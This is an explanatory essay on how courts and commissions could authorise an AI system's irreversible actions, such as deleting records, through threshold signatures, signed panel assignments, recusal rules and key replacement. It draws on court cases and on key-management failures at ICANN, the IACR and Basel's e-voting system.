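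Judge A's commitment of 18 doesn't reveal her vote, because a no vote with r = 9 would also have given 18. The same is true with real key sizes, so nobody could work out a vote from the published commitment, even with unlimited computing power. Giving r to a clerk would reveal a judge's vote, so each judge splits her r into random parts and sends one to each colleague, much as in distributed key generation. Each judge then announces only the sum of the parts she holds.

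Each judge must also prove in zero knowledge that she committed to 0 or 1. Otherwise A could commit to 2 and carry the order alone. The power of 2 that gives 3 must also be unknown to everyone, because someone who knew it could change her vote after committing to it. In this example the power is 8, which is easy to find, but with real key sizes it would be hard to find. A quantum computer could find it, and so would endanger the count even though it could not reveal the votes.

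Announcing a total of 2 reveals that someone dissented. A court that has to hide this can instead prove that the total is at least 2, without revealing the total. The nine-member commission could have each member also commit to whether they abstained, then prove that more than half of the members present who did not abstain voted yes. In each case the members sign their own commitments, so the gate can check who took part but not how they voted.

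This hides votes only if the dissenter also publishes a commitment. If B doesn't, the gate receives commitments from only two judges and proof of two yes votes, which reveals that both voted yes.

### The holdout

Judge B is a holdout if the gate requires all three signatures, because she can stop an order by not signing. If the gate requires only two, she cannot stop the order, and nothing shows that A and C listened to her or even told her about it. Even when two judges may proceed without an absent colleague, they are not entitled to decide a case without her knowledge.

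A legal duty to sign, as in Germany, doesn't solve this for a gate, because disciplining a judge who refuses takes far longer than most orders can be delayed. In a body where signing means voting yes, the duty would also force B to make a false statement.

A lower threshold stops B from blocking an order by refusing to sign, but it leaves doubt about whether B had a say. An attendance roll like the commission's helps only a little, because B can refuse to sign that too, and the gate again cannot tell a judge who refused from one nobody invited.

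For a court that publishes dissents, the best option seems to be to let B sign her own statement, containing the order's digest and recording that she took part and voted against it. The gate would act on two yes votes once it received B's signed vote or 72 hours had passed since it notified her. B could delay the order by at most three days by staying silent. If a clerk deleted her dissent from the file, the gate would wait the full three days, so the deletion could never speed up the order. A thief with two stolen keys would also have to wait, and B would receive notice of an order she had never heard of.

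Like any waiting period, this one needs a legal basis, in this case because it gives an outvoted judge a new power to delay. In urgent cases, the panel would also need a temporary ban on exports during the wait.

### When a signed refusal becomes a veto

A draft protocol for AI agents already includes signed refusals. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) describes how several named people can approve an agent's action before it happens. The draft comes from a company, EMILIA Protocol, and the internet standards body IETF has not adopted it. Someone who refuses signs a denial, which remains as "durable, attributable evidence" of the dissent. Whoever relies on the approvals can count the denial against the action.

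For a court, a denial is better than silence because it shows that B received the order and rejected it, so she cannot easily claim later that she never saw it. But a denial is also final, because under the underlying protocol, set out separately in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a denied authorization can never become an approved one.

Suppose an order needs two approvals out of three, A and C approve, and B denies. If B's denial ends only her own part, the order passes and her dissent is recorded. If it ends the whole attempt, B has a veto. The drafts can support either reading. Schrock requires software to accept two approvals out of three when the third person has not signed, and includes a test to catch programs that require all three. The first reading fits this rule because the two approvals still suffice. On the second, the order would pass if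 B did not sign but fail if she signed a denial, and the result could depend on whether she signed before A and C had both approved.

A and C could start again after a denial, but they would need new signatures, and B could deny that attempt too. Commercial approval software varies in whether one refusal is enough to block a request. According to HCL Software's *Rejected approvals*, if the third of five required approvers refuses, the process stops and the last two can no longer respond. In Flero's *Multi-party approvals*, one rejection blocks a request under the "all approvers" setting but counts as only one vote against it under "majority".

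None of Schrock's ten checks for the quorum gate tests for a denial. A file with valid approvals from A and C can therefore pass even if someone has removed B's denial from it. A body that wants a real veto would have to either record denials where the gate can find them, not just in a file that others can edit, or require the veto holder's signature.

Letting whoever relies on the approvals decide what effect a dissent has creates another veto. In the benefits case, the losing agency could treat B's dissent as a reason not to delete the records, and so overturn a lawful 2 to 1 decision. When a body decides by majority, a denial should close only the denier's own vote, and the gate should record it but give it no further effect.

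### A 2 to 1 order to delete

One could argue that the AI system needs none of these records, only proof that the panel decided, while the public needs the names. The court could then send the gate a threshold signature and publish the opinion and the dissent separately. This would be simple, and at a court with secret votes it would keep the losing agency from learning which judges had ruled against it, which a signature list would reveal.

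Suppose A and C vote to delete the 4,000 records, B votes against, and the gate receives a valid two-of-three threshold signature. Before the system deletes anything, the registry discovers that someone stole A's laptop, which held her key share, the day before the signing. The signature does not show whether A's share was used, so the gate would have to hold every order the panel had signed since the theft until the judges confirmed it.

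With a signature list, the gate could detect that the order depended on A's vote and hold it until she confirmed that vote. If all three judges had signed, B and C would still have made a majority without her. In a 2 to 1 decision, losing either majority vote leaves only one vote for the order. But a two-of-three threshold signature looks the same after a 2 to 1 vote as after a unanimous one. Publishing the names later would help to find out what went wrong, but it would not restore the records.

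For an irreversible action, the gate needs both the outcome and a way to check, before the system acts, that the decisive votes came from the judges they seem to come from.

The claim that the public needs the names is also too broad. The EU court functions without disclosing how its judges voted. Parties do need to know who sat on their case so that they can object to a judge with a conflict of interest, but they don't need to know how she voted to do that.

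A court that publishes dissents gains little by hiding the names from the gate, and a signature list with a separate signed dissent gives the gate more to check. A court with secret votes could give the gate the names of everyone who took part and a proof of the hidden count. If A's laptop were then stolen, the gate would have to hold every order she had taken part in, because it could not identify the ones where her vote made no difference.

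## Recused members and panels chosen case by case

A judge can hold a valid key and still have no right to sign a particular order. Recusal means a member steps aside from one matter but keeps her seat. Disqualification means the law bars her from the matter, whether or not she agrees. US federal judges must step aside if they are a party to a case, have a financial interest in it or might reasonably appear partial, according to the summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Will* (1980). Panel assignment means choosing which members hear a case.

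Recusals and assignments change who may sign from one case to the next, but most threshold schemes set the signers only once, when the group creates its key. Garg, Jain and colleagues point out in *hinTS* that this setup fixes both the threshold and the signers, so changing either requires a new setup.

### One key for nine judges

Suppose the nine judges share one key that needs five shares to sign, and the chief judge has assigned A, B and C to the benefits case. The panel can't sign an order even when all three members agree. They would need two judges who never heard the case to sign with them. Any five of the six judges outside the panel could also sign an order in the case.

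A threshold of three lets a unanimous panel sign, but it also lets any other three judges sign. Of the 84 possible groups of three, only one is the panel, and 20 contain no member of it. If B votes against the deletion and refuses to sign, A and C cannot issue the order, even though the law allows them to. Lowering the threshold to two would let them sign, but it would let any other two judges sign as well, and only three of the 36 possible pairs consist of panel members.

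Recusal causes the same problem in the nine-member commission, which has no panels. Suppose a commissioner steps aside because her husband's firm maintains the voter roll. If any five of the nine members can jointly sign with the commission's key, 70 of the 126 possible groups of five include her, and the signature would not show whether she took part.

### A new key for each panel

The court could instead give each panel its own two-of-three key. It would need 84 keys to cover every possible panel, and each judge would hold 28 shares. A court of 29 judges would need 3,654 keys, with 378 shares for each judge. Storing them is easy, but the three judges on each panel have to create their key together or trust a dealer, and when a judge retires, her successor needs 378 new shares. The court would do better to create a key only when a case comes in, and to repeat the distributed key generation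 if a recusal brings in a replacement.

Ethereum, a large blockchain, has a similar problem with its committees. About every 27 hours, it picks 512 computers at random to confirm the state of the chain. According to Garg and colleagues, generating a shared key for each committee would be complicated and take a lot of resources, so Ethereum uses a multisignature, and whoever checks it needs all 512 public keys.

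Some newer threshold schemes let members choose their own keys and combine them for any group later. *Threshold Signatures in the Multiverse* (Baird, Garg and colleagues, 2023) starts from the curve that passes through the members' keys. Suppose judges A, B and C have picked the private keys 3, 2 and 5. If these are the values at positions 1, 2 and 3, exactly one curve of degree two passes through them. Its value at 0 is 8, which can serve as the panel's private key although nobody knows it. Three points determine the curve, so all three judges would have to sign. But if everyone knew one more point, such as the value at −1, which is 17, or 6 modulo 11, any two judges could supply the other two points needed.

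Publishing such points is dangerous when judges sit on several panels, because each point gives an equation that contains their private keys. Suppose A and B sit on two panels, each time with a different dishonest colleague. Once the colleagues put in their own keys, they might get 6a + 3b = 2 and 3a + 3b = 4, where a and b are A's and B's keys. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3a = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. So a is 3 and b is 2, and the colleagues can sign as A or B.

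Baird and colleagues avoid this by using only powers of the extra points, which anyone can compute from the public keys. For each new group, members also send one message with a random contribution, which prevents forgeries. Two of the three judges are enough for this step. Garg and colleagues' scheme does not need this step. Members publish some extra data with their public keys, and anyone can then compute a joint key for a chosen group. In their tests, combining signatures from 1,000 signers took less than half a second, and checking the result took 17.5 milliseconds.

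This approach, called silent setup, removes most of the work of making a key for each panel. Wu (2026) notes in *Silent Threshold Cryptography from Pairings* that it still depends on a set of public numbers that somebody has to generate properly once, and lists a version that resists quantum computers as an open problem. The gain is small for a panel of three, since a gate can easily check two or three ordinary signatures. With any of these schemes, somebody must still tell the gate which judges have the case. Otherwise, the key of judges A, B and C would also work in a case that belongs to D, E and F.

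### A signed assignment

If the gate needs the assignment anyway, the judges may as well keep their individual keys. The chief judge signs a short record of the case number, the names A, B and C, the rule that two of them decide, and a version number. The judges put the digest of this record into the order they sign. The gate checks the assignment, confirms that all three were eligible to sit, and then counts only their signatures.

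If C discovers a conflict of interest, the chief judge signs version two, which names a replacement or allows A and B to continue without C. C's key still works in his other cases, and no judge needs a new key.

However, a clerk could hide version two, just as he could hide the commission's "no" ballots, and the gate would then accept C's signature under version one. To prevent this, the gate should require the chief judge to confirm in a signed statement, made after the panel has signed its order, that version one is still current. If that statement is missing, the gate waits.

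Individual keys with a signed assignment seem the best fit for a court that can reveal to the gate who took part. But this arrangement gives a lot of power to whoever signs the assignment. A chief judge who wants the records deleted can pick two colleagues who are likely to agree. A thief who has her assignment key can steal any two judges' keys and then assign those judges to the case.

A court can reduce this risk by drawing panels at random and requiring a second official to sign the assignment. It should also publish the names before the hearing so the parties have time to object. These steps might not catch an honest mistake about who may sit.

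### Three judges who could not act together

The US Supreme Court case *Nguyen v. United States* (2003) arose from such a mistake. Nguyen and Phan, who had been convicted of drug offences in Guam, appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which was holding a special sitting on the island. The panel consisted of the circuit's chief judge, another Ninth Circuit judge, and the chief judge of the federal court in the Northern Mariana Islands, whom the circuit's chief judge had invited. The panel unanimously upheld the convictions.

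The visiting judge was not eligible, although he had the title of district judge. He had a ten-year term and the president could remove him for cause, whereas federal appeals court judges hold office for life. The statute lets a circuit's chief judge bring in "district judges within the circuit", which the Supreme Court read as covering only judges of the regular federal district courts. It noted that a purely literal reading would also have let the chief judge borrow district judges from the state courts of Alaska or Nevada.

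The government admitted the mistake but argued that the judgments should stand because the two men had not objected in the appeals court and the other two judges were a quorum who agreed with each other. The Supreme Court voted five to four to vacate the judgments and send the appeals back to a properly formed panel. Justice Stevens wrote that even the parties' express consent could not have cured the defect. Two judges may finish a case as a quorum if the third dies or has to withdraw, he explained, but the statute requires three judges at the start. He thought it "at least highly doubtful" that the two could have served as a panel by themselves.

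Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the appointment was wrong but saw no reason to repeat the appeals. The two men had known who was on the panel more than a week before the hearing and complained only after losing. Nobody had accused the visiting judge of bias or incompetence, and the evidence against the two men was overwhelming.

A gate that only counted signatures would have wrongly accepted this panel's decision. Discarding the visitor's signature and accepting the other two would also have been wrong, although those two would have been enough if the third judge had been eligible and then fallen ill. Before applying the two-vote rule, the gate therefore has to check that all three judges were eligible when the chief judge formed the panel. It can do this only if the assignment keeps the original names and records later withdrawals separately, because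 a record listing just "A and C" as the current panel would not show why the third judge was missing.

The date matters too. In 1960 the Supreme Court set aside a decision of a full appeals court because Judge Medina had taken part after retiring. He had still been in active service when the court agreed to rehear the case three months before he left. A gate should therefore also check eligibility on the day of the decision. (That need not be the day of signing, since a German judge may sign later for a decision she has already made.)

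Some defects do not invalidate a decision. In *Nguyen*, the Court cited an 1891 case in which a judge was assigned to replace a disabled colleague, but the colleague had died. The Court let the judge's acts stand because the flaw was merely technical. A program could not reliably tell technical flaws from those that invalidate a decision. If it finds an irregular assignment, it should hold the order and send the question to a court.

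### When too few members are left

The US Supreme Court has nine justices and needs six for a quorum (US Government Publishing Office, 2010), so four recusals stop it from hearing a case normally. In May 2025 five justices took no part in *Baker v. Coates*, a dispute over alleged plagiarism by the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates. They gave no official reasons, according to the watchdog group CREW's *Five Supreme Court Justices recused from the same case*. The title of the campaign group Fix the Court's *Multiple Recusals — Finally — in Petition Involving Justices' Book Publisher* (2025) suggests that the likely reason was the justices' ties to the publisher.

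The case still ended with an order. Under FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 2109*, if the court lacks a quorum and most of the qualified justices think it cannot hear the case in the next term either, it must affirm the lower court's judgment, with the same effect as a tied vote. The remaining four justices took that view, so the US Supreme Court (2025) affirmed. Bloomberg Government's *Five Justices Sit Out as Court Affirms Coates Copyright Win* (2025) reports that this left in place a ruling that cleared Coates, Oprah Winfrey and several companies.

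A gate that always required six participants would block this lawful order, but one that accepted four in every case would let any four justices decide anything. The statute allows the four to issue only one order, and a gate can apply the same limit. It could accept four signatures only on a standard text that affirms the judgment, and only if the file also contains five signed recusals. Removing a recusal from the file could then only delay the order.

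The standard order may still have drastic effects. Suppose a lower court had ordered the agency to delete the 4,000 records but suspended the deletion during the appeal. An automatic affirmance would let the deletion go ahead even though no higher court had examined the case. Lawmakers who write such a rule for AI systems may prefer to keep irreversible steps suspended until replacement judges can hear the appeal. If a commission's law provides no fallback, the commission cannot act without a quorum, and the gate should not apply a fallback of its own.

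Judges may nevertheless hear a case in which they have an interest if virtually all other available judges share that interest and nobody else could decide it, as Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity*. He quotes the maxim "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019) traces the principle to England in 1430. In *Evans v. Gore* (1920), a federal judge challenged the income tax on his salary, and the Supreme Court decided the case even though all his colleagues had the same financial interest. The Court also decided *Will*, which concerned Congress's repeal of pay increases for federal judges, because the parties would otherwise have had no court to go to.

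Automating the rule of necessity by letting every member sign once all of them have a conflict would invite abuse. Suppose seven of the nine commissioners have a conflict and the other two are likely to rule against a company. The company could accuse those two of bias. If the gate treated the accusation as a proven conflict, it would reinstate all nine, including any who stood to gain from the company's success.

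The gate should therefore accept conflicted members only after a signed finding that necessity applies in that one case. The people who make that finding will often be conflicted themselves. In an order that Leagle reproduces, a court cited *Will* when it rejected a request to disqualify all seven of its justices. The court issued the order on the authority of its chief justice, presumably one of the seven. Since nobody impartial may be available to sign such a finding, the court should at least publish the finding and its reasons before the AI system acts.

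### A conflict discovered after the deletion

Suppose the assignment in the benefits case was in order, A and C voted to delete the records, and B voted against deletion. The gate accepted the order on 2 March, and the AI system erased the records on 5 March. In April, a newspaper reported that C is the claimant's brother-in-law.

C's signature still verifies, as it should, because he did sign the order, and treating it as a forgery would make the record false. The registry should add a dated note about the allegation next to the signature, and later add the court's finding. The note must show that the conflict existed on 2 March, even though the gate had no record of it until April, so that later readers don't mistake the order for one from an undisputed panel.

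A court with the power to review the order should decide whether it stands. In an 1893 case about a judge whom a statute barred from hearing an appeal, the Supreme Court called the resulting decree "unlawful, and perhaps absolutely void" and said that a reviewing court should certainly set it aside. The word "perhaps" leaves open whether the order has legal force until then. An AI system should not decide that question itself. It should suspend any remaining steps, such as erasing the backup copies, and notify the judges and the parties. A newspaper report may justify a short suspension, but keeping the order on hold should require a signed decision from a judge other than C. Otherwise the agency could stop any order by spreading a rumour about one of the judges.

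Without C's vote, the result was one to one, so his vote was decisive. If C had been the dissenter, A and B would still have had two votes. Even then, the order might not stand, because C took part in the deliberations and may have influenced the others. In *Nguyen*, the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing even though both eligible judges had voted for the result.

Deleted records cannot be recovered if a court later sets the order aside. To guard against this, the system could first lock the records so that no official can read them, then erase them once the time for objections has passed. The judges would have to approve this delay in the order, because the agency had no right to hold the records and locking them still preserves a copy. During the delay, the system should unlock the records only on a new order from a properly formed panel. C should not have sat, but that does not prove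 that the agency was entitled to the data, and a new panel might order the deletion again.

After the final erasure, the system can give the court a log of what it erased, when, and under which order, along with any decisions that depended on the missing records. If the system stopped somebody's benefit because a file was gone, a court may still be able to restore the payment. The registry should also search for C's other cases involving the same family, and with individual signatures it can find every order he signed.

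## Replacing key holders and recovering from lost keys

A judge should not be able to sign new orders after she leaves the court, but if she only steps aside from one case, she still needs her key for the others. If every judge has an individual key, the court replaces the departing judge's key on the roster with her successor's. A shared threshold key is harder to hand over, because the departing judge keeps her key share and the gate checks signatures only against the group's public key. Courts must also plan for a judge who is still in office but has lost her key.

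### New shares of the same key

A thief who copies Judge A's share in January and Judge C's in June has enough to sign for a two-of-three panel. In 1995 Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung published a defence called proactive refresh. The members regularly replace their shares while the key stays the same, so a thief must steal enough shares between one refresh and the next.

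In the earlier example of Shamir sharing, the panel's private key is 7 and the shares of A, B and C are 10, 2 and 5, which lie on the line 7 + 3z modulo 11. To refresh the shares, each judge picks a line that is zero at z = 0 and sends each of the other judges their value on it. A picks 4z, B picks 3z and C picks 2z. A's values on the three lines are 4, 3 and 2, and she adds them to her old share of 10 to get 19, which is 8 modulo 11. B adds 8, 6 and 4 to her 2 to get 20, which is 9, and C adds 12, 9 and 6 to his 5 to get 32, which is 10. The new shares lie on the line 7 + z, so the private key is still 7 and the public key is still 13. A thief who combines A's old share with C's new share gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 10 = 120, which is 10 modulo 11 instead of 7.

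Refresh keeps the same holders. In 1997 Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia showed how one group can pass a shared secret to another, even if the new group has a different size or threshold. Suppose Judge B retires and Judge D takes her place. A and C can carry out this resharing from their original shares, without B's help:

1. A splits her share, 10, using the line 10 + 2z. The pieces are 12 (or 1) for herself, 14 (or 3) for D and 16 (or 5) for C.
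2. C splits his share, 5, using the line 5 + 4z. The pieces are 9 for A, 13 (or 2) for D and 17 (or 6) for himself.
3. Each member of the new panel multiplies the piece from A by A's weight, 7, and the piece from C by C's weight, 5, and adds the results. A gets 7 × 1 + 5 × 9 = 52, or 8. D gets 7 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 31, or 9. C gets 7 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 65, or 10.

The new shares happen to be the same as those after the refresh, and they still reconstruct the private key 7. For A and D, the weights are 2 and 10, and 2 × 8 + 10 × 9 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11.

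C could ruin the handover by splitting a wrong number, such as 6. The new shares would then belong to the private key 1, and the panel could no longer sign under its public key. Feldman's check, which the judges used earlier on the dealer, prevents this. Everyone can already use the published powers to compute 2 raised to C's share, which is 2^5 = 32, or 9, and C must publish a matching power for the start of his new line. If he starts from 6, he has to publish 2^6 = 64, or 18, instead of 9, and the others reject his pieces.

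Shoup (2025) presents a simple way to send such pieces encrypted, with proof that they are correct. It is a minor variation on known techniques, some of which are more efficient, but Shoup expects acceptable performance for groups of up to about 13 that generate or reshare a key only occasionally, which would suit a nine-member commission. CHURP, which Sai Krishna Deepak Maram, Fan Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, is for larger groups whose members change often, such as the computers that run a blockchain. Few courts change their judges often enough to need it. An attacker might control some old holders and some new ones during a handover, so CHURP temporarily raises the number of shares needed to recover the secret.

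### Former members who keep their shares

An old share and a new share don't recover the key together. Combining A's old share, 10, with D's new one, 9, gives 2 × 10 + 10 × 9 = 110, which leaves 0 when divided by 11, not the key, 7. But resharing doesn't erase the old shares. If A kept hers, she and the retired B can still combine 10 and 2 to get 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40, which leaves 7.

A and B could therefore sign an order next week or in twenty years without C or D knowing, and the gate would accept it because the public key is still 13. B has left the court, but she can still sign an order with the help of one former colleague.

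A handover removes the old group's power only if at least n − t + 1 of its n members delete their shares, leaving fewer than t. That means two of three judges or five of nine commissioners. This has to hold for every past set of shares. If the commission has changed its shares ten times, there are ten old sets, and any five surviving shares from the same set are enough to sign forever.

The simplest remedy is to require members to delete their old shares, but nobody can prove that no copies remain. A phone may have backed up the share without its owner's knowledge. A member's signed statement that she has deleted her share can help a prosecutor if she lied, but it doesn't stop the gate from accepting a forged order.

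Hardware that never releases a share gives better protection if the departing member returns the device. However, the device must then do the resharing itself, splitting its share and encrypting the pieces for the new holders' devices, which an ordinary signing card can't do. The share is also lost if the device breaks.

The group can also generate a new key and have the gate accept its public key in place of the old one. Old shares are then useless for new orders, even if every former member kept one. But if the gate accepts any new key signed with the old one, former members can use their old shares to install a key of their own. An official outside the group should therefore confirm the change, and the gate should stop accepting new orders under the old key as soon as it accepts the new one. It can keep the old public key to verify orders that it recorded before the change.

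With individual keys, the court revokes B's key by updating the roster, which works even if neither B nor anyone else has deleted anything. A gate with an outdated copy of the roster would still accept her signature, so it has to check for updates before it acts. Whoever can edit the roster also gains a good deal of power.

A court that can't be sure its members delete their shares should change the public key whenever someone leaves, but it then gives up one of the main advantages of a threshold signature, a public key that stays the same.

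### The holders of the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A chain of digital signatures protects its answers from forgery, and the root key-signing key is at the top of that chain. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the key in hardware modules at two guarded sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, and at least three of them normally take part whenever staff use the key. Another seven volunteers hold smart cards, five of which are needed to recover the key from an encrypted backup.

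A crypto officer holds a metal key to a deposit box in the site's safe, not a share she could use at home. The box contains smart cards that help activate the module. When an officer steps down, ICANN chooses a successor from other volunteers and hands over the role at one of its regular key ceremonies, which it broadcasts online. A former officer who has copied her metal key can't use the copy without getting into the guarded site and its safe. ICANN therefore relies on restricting physical access, whereas a court with threshold shares would have to rely on the deletion of old shares.

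This arrangement depends on working equipment and on people being able to travel. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by a few days. In April, during the pandemic, several officers sent their metal keys to ICANN, and staff opened the boxes while the officers watched remotely. The staff prepared signatures for nine months instead of the usual three so that the next ceremonies could wait. The required number of metal keys was present, but ICANN's employees held them that day instead of the officers. A court would have the same problem if it let its registry hold judges' signing cards in an emergency, and the judges would not be watching by video.

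ICANN has also replaced the root key itself. The software that checks domain names has to know the new public key, and ICANN postponed the first change from October 2017 to October 2018 because too many systems seemed unready. It scheduled the second for 11 October 2026. A court with a single gate could change its key much faster, but if hundreds of agencies ran their own gates, the court would need a similar transition period.

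### An elected council with emergency powers

Arbitrum is a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and the holders of its token vote on how to run it. They also elect a Security Council of 12 members, nine of whom can together change the network's software immediately in an emergency. Each member signs with their own key, and a program on the blockchain counts the signatures, so the council uses a signature list.

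Under Arbitrum's 2023 constitution, the council's 12 seats form two groups of six, and one group came up for election every six months. After an election, a program replaces the outgoing members' keys with those of the winners. The former members can keep their old keys, but the council's program no longer counts signatures made with them. Until the keys are replaced, outgoing members can still sign, even if they lost the election. Nine members, or enough of the token holders, can also vote to remove a member before her term ends.

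In April 2026 the council used its emergency powers after a theft from KelpDAO, a financial service for cryptocurrency. Arbitrum announced that the council had moved 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, from an address connected to the theft into a frozen wallet. The address's owner had not signed the transfer. Only another Arbitrum governance decision could release the money.

The council's signing rule required nine members to agree, but their signatures could not establish whether the money was stolen or whether the emergency justified taking it. The constitution requires the council to publish a report after an emergency action, so voters can judge its members at a later election. If a court ordered records deleted, a report afterwards would come too late to save them.

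### A judge who died before the decision came out

Both ICANN and Arbitrum replace their key holders between decisions. In *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered what happens when a judge dies after voting but before the court issues its decision.

Aileen Rizo sued the school authority in Fresno, California, for paying her less than men doing the same work. Eleven judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case. Judge Stephen Reinhardt wrote an opinion in her favour but died on 29 March 2018. The court issued the opinion on 9 April and counted his vote, explaining in a footnote that the judges had finished voting and settled the text before he died.

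Only five of the ten remaining judges had joined Reinhardt's opinion. The other five agreed that Rizo should win, but for different reasons. Reinhardt's vote therefore gave his opinion a majority, which meant it would bind later panels of the Ninth Circuit.

The Supreme Court held that Reinhardt's vote could not count because judges can change their minds until their court releases a decision, and he died before that happened. It wrote that federal judges "are appointed for life, not for eternity". It set the judgment aside and sent the case back, although all ten living judges had voted for the same result.

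Suppose Judges A and C sign the deletion order on Friday, B votes against it, A dies on Sunday and the clerk releases the order on Monday. Under the rule in *Yovino*, only C's vote remains in favour. A threshold signature from A and C would still verify on Monday, and nobody could remove A's part from it. With a signature list, the gate can discount A's signature if the roster records her death. The gate also needs a trustworthy record of when the clerk released the order, because a clerk who wanted the records deleted could backdate the release to Saturday.

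If a member leaves between signing and release, the gate should hold the order until the remaining members confirm it. Subtracting the departed member's vote isn't always enough. In *Yovino*, the gate would have removed Reinhardt's vote, counted ten others for Rizo, and released a judgment that the Supreme Court set aside.

The rule would also be wrong for a German court, where a judge's vote still counts if she dies after the panel has announced its decision. The gate therefore has to apply the date that counts in its own legal system.

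### The election that cryptographers could not count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost access to the result of its 2025 election. Its members had voted for about a month to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. They used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees held the means to decrypt the result, and the association's rules required all three to take part. The association explained that this prevented any two trustees from decrypting individual votes or working out the result without the third (quoted in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*).

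One of the three key holders lost his private key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) identifies him as Moti Yung, who had developed proactive refresh with three co-authors 30 years earlier.

A small example shows why the other two trustees couldn't help. Suppose the three trustees' private keys are 3, 5 and 2, and two people have voted yes. The system represents this total as 2^2 = 4 and hides it by multiplying it by a mask, 13, which gives 52, or 6 modulo 23. It also publishes the number 16, from which the trustees can together compute the mask. They each raise 16 to their private key, which gives 2, 6 and 3 modulo 23. The product is 36, or 13 modulo 23, and dividing 6 by 13 modulo 23 gives back the 4. Without the third trustee, the other two get only 2 × 6 = 12. They don't know the third trustee's number, and each possible value would give a different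 election result.

The association annulled the election and immediately started a new one in which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. It also announced a written procedure for handling the keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee. According to a comment on Schneier's post, Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

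Another commenter asked whether any two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. They could, and the association accepted this added risk to the secrecy of its members' votes to make losing all the votes less likely.

### The ballot box that Basel could not open

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had a similar failure in a public vote in March 2026. About 10,300 citizens living abroad and a small number of voters with disabilities could vote online in the federal referendums of 8 March. The canton received 2,048 electronic votes and could not decrypt any of them. A government spokesman told Swissinfo that officials had tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, and that none had worked (*E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026).

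The canton's rules, Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (2025), describe how it held the key. Each vote has two passwords, one for an administration board and one for an electoral board, and software uses them to generate the keys that encrypt and decrypt the ballots. The canton stores the passwords on separate USB sticks, each with a PIN, and makes backups. Different people keep the sticks, so that the passwords come together only for decryption. The computers are in a safe with an eight-digit PIN, and two groups of people each know four of the digits.

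On this description, both passwords were necessary and the extra sticks held backups, so the three sticks were not shares of which any two would be enough. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a security researcher who has tested the voting system, gives a slightly different account based on the system's public specification. In that account, the decryption key is generated from the passwords of at least two members of the electoral board, and the sticks probably held those passwords. The passwords have 24 to 64 characters, which makes them too long to guess, and the software erases them after generating the key.

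Officials have given conflicting accounts of what failed. The spokesman mentioned three sticks, but Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026) reports that the canton's chancellery described a problem with one. A member of the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, the canton's parliament, asked the government which account was correct and whether there had been a backup.

Two outside experts have suggested causes, but neither has direct evidence. Stefan Rothenbühler, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*, suspected a mistake in the canton's offices and mentioned that people often forget when a key expires. Reversemode considers it implausible that three secure sticks would fail at once and suspects sabotage. Many such sticks erase themselves after several wrong PINs to protect against thieves, so somebody with access to them could have destroyed the passwords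 without being able to read them.

The canton commissioned an external investigation and suspended online voting until the end of 2026. Prosecutors opened a criminal case after police specialists found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. On 17 March the canton's government upheld a voter's complaint and found that it had violated her political rights. She appealed because she also wanted it to address whether the chancellery had neglected its duty of care. The Federal Supreme Court declared the appeal inadmissible because she had already won what she asked for. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported this on 30 November, when the trials in Basel were still suspended, and described the cause only as a technical failure.

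The missing votes did not change the outcome of the referendums, which had clear majorities. But unlike the cryptographers, voters in Basel could not vote again. One voter asked for another way to vote as soon as the canton told her about the problem, but it was too late.

### Losing a signing key

The IACR and Basel both lost decryption keys, and with them everything those keys protected. Losing a signing key is less serious, because orders a judge has already signed can still be verified, and she can sign new ones with a new key if the gate accepts it.

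The court must arrange in advance for replacing lost keys. If each judge has her own key, someone who knows the judge confirms her identity, and the court adds her new key to the roster and revokes the old one. A thief may find it easier to pose as a judge who has lost her key than to steal a key, so the court should notify the judge and her colleagues through a separate channel and wait a day or two before the new key takes effect.

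In a threshold scheme, the other members can restore a lost share if enough of them take part. Suppose A, D and C on the new panel hold the shares 8, 9 and 10, and D loses hers. Her position is halfway between those of A and C, so her share is half of 8 plus half of 10, or 4 from A and 5 from C. If they sent D these numbers, she could work out both of their shares. A and C therefore agree on a random number, say 3, which A adds and C subtracts. D receives 7 and 2 and adds them to get 9. A 1995 paper by Herzberg and colleagues includes a procedure for restoring shares.

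If signing requires all three of the panel's key shares, losing one makes the key unusable, and the panel needs a new key. A gate that accepts only orders signed with the old key would then block every order, including one to stop the AI system. Somebody other than the panel must be able to replace the key, or at least pause the system, while the court resolves the problem.

A court can accidentally make its judges' keys necessary for decryption as well as signing. Before an irreversible deletion, it may want the agency to lock the 4,000 records for a few weeks. If the agency encrypts them under a key that needs all three judges, losing one judge's key makes the records permanently unreadable. The agency should lock the records with ordinary access controls instead, or the judges should use a decryption key that still works if one share is lost.

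### Two keys or three

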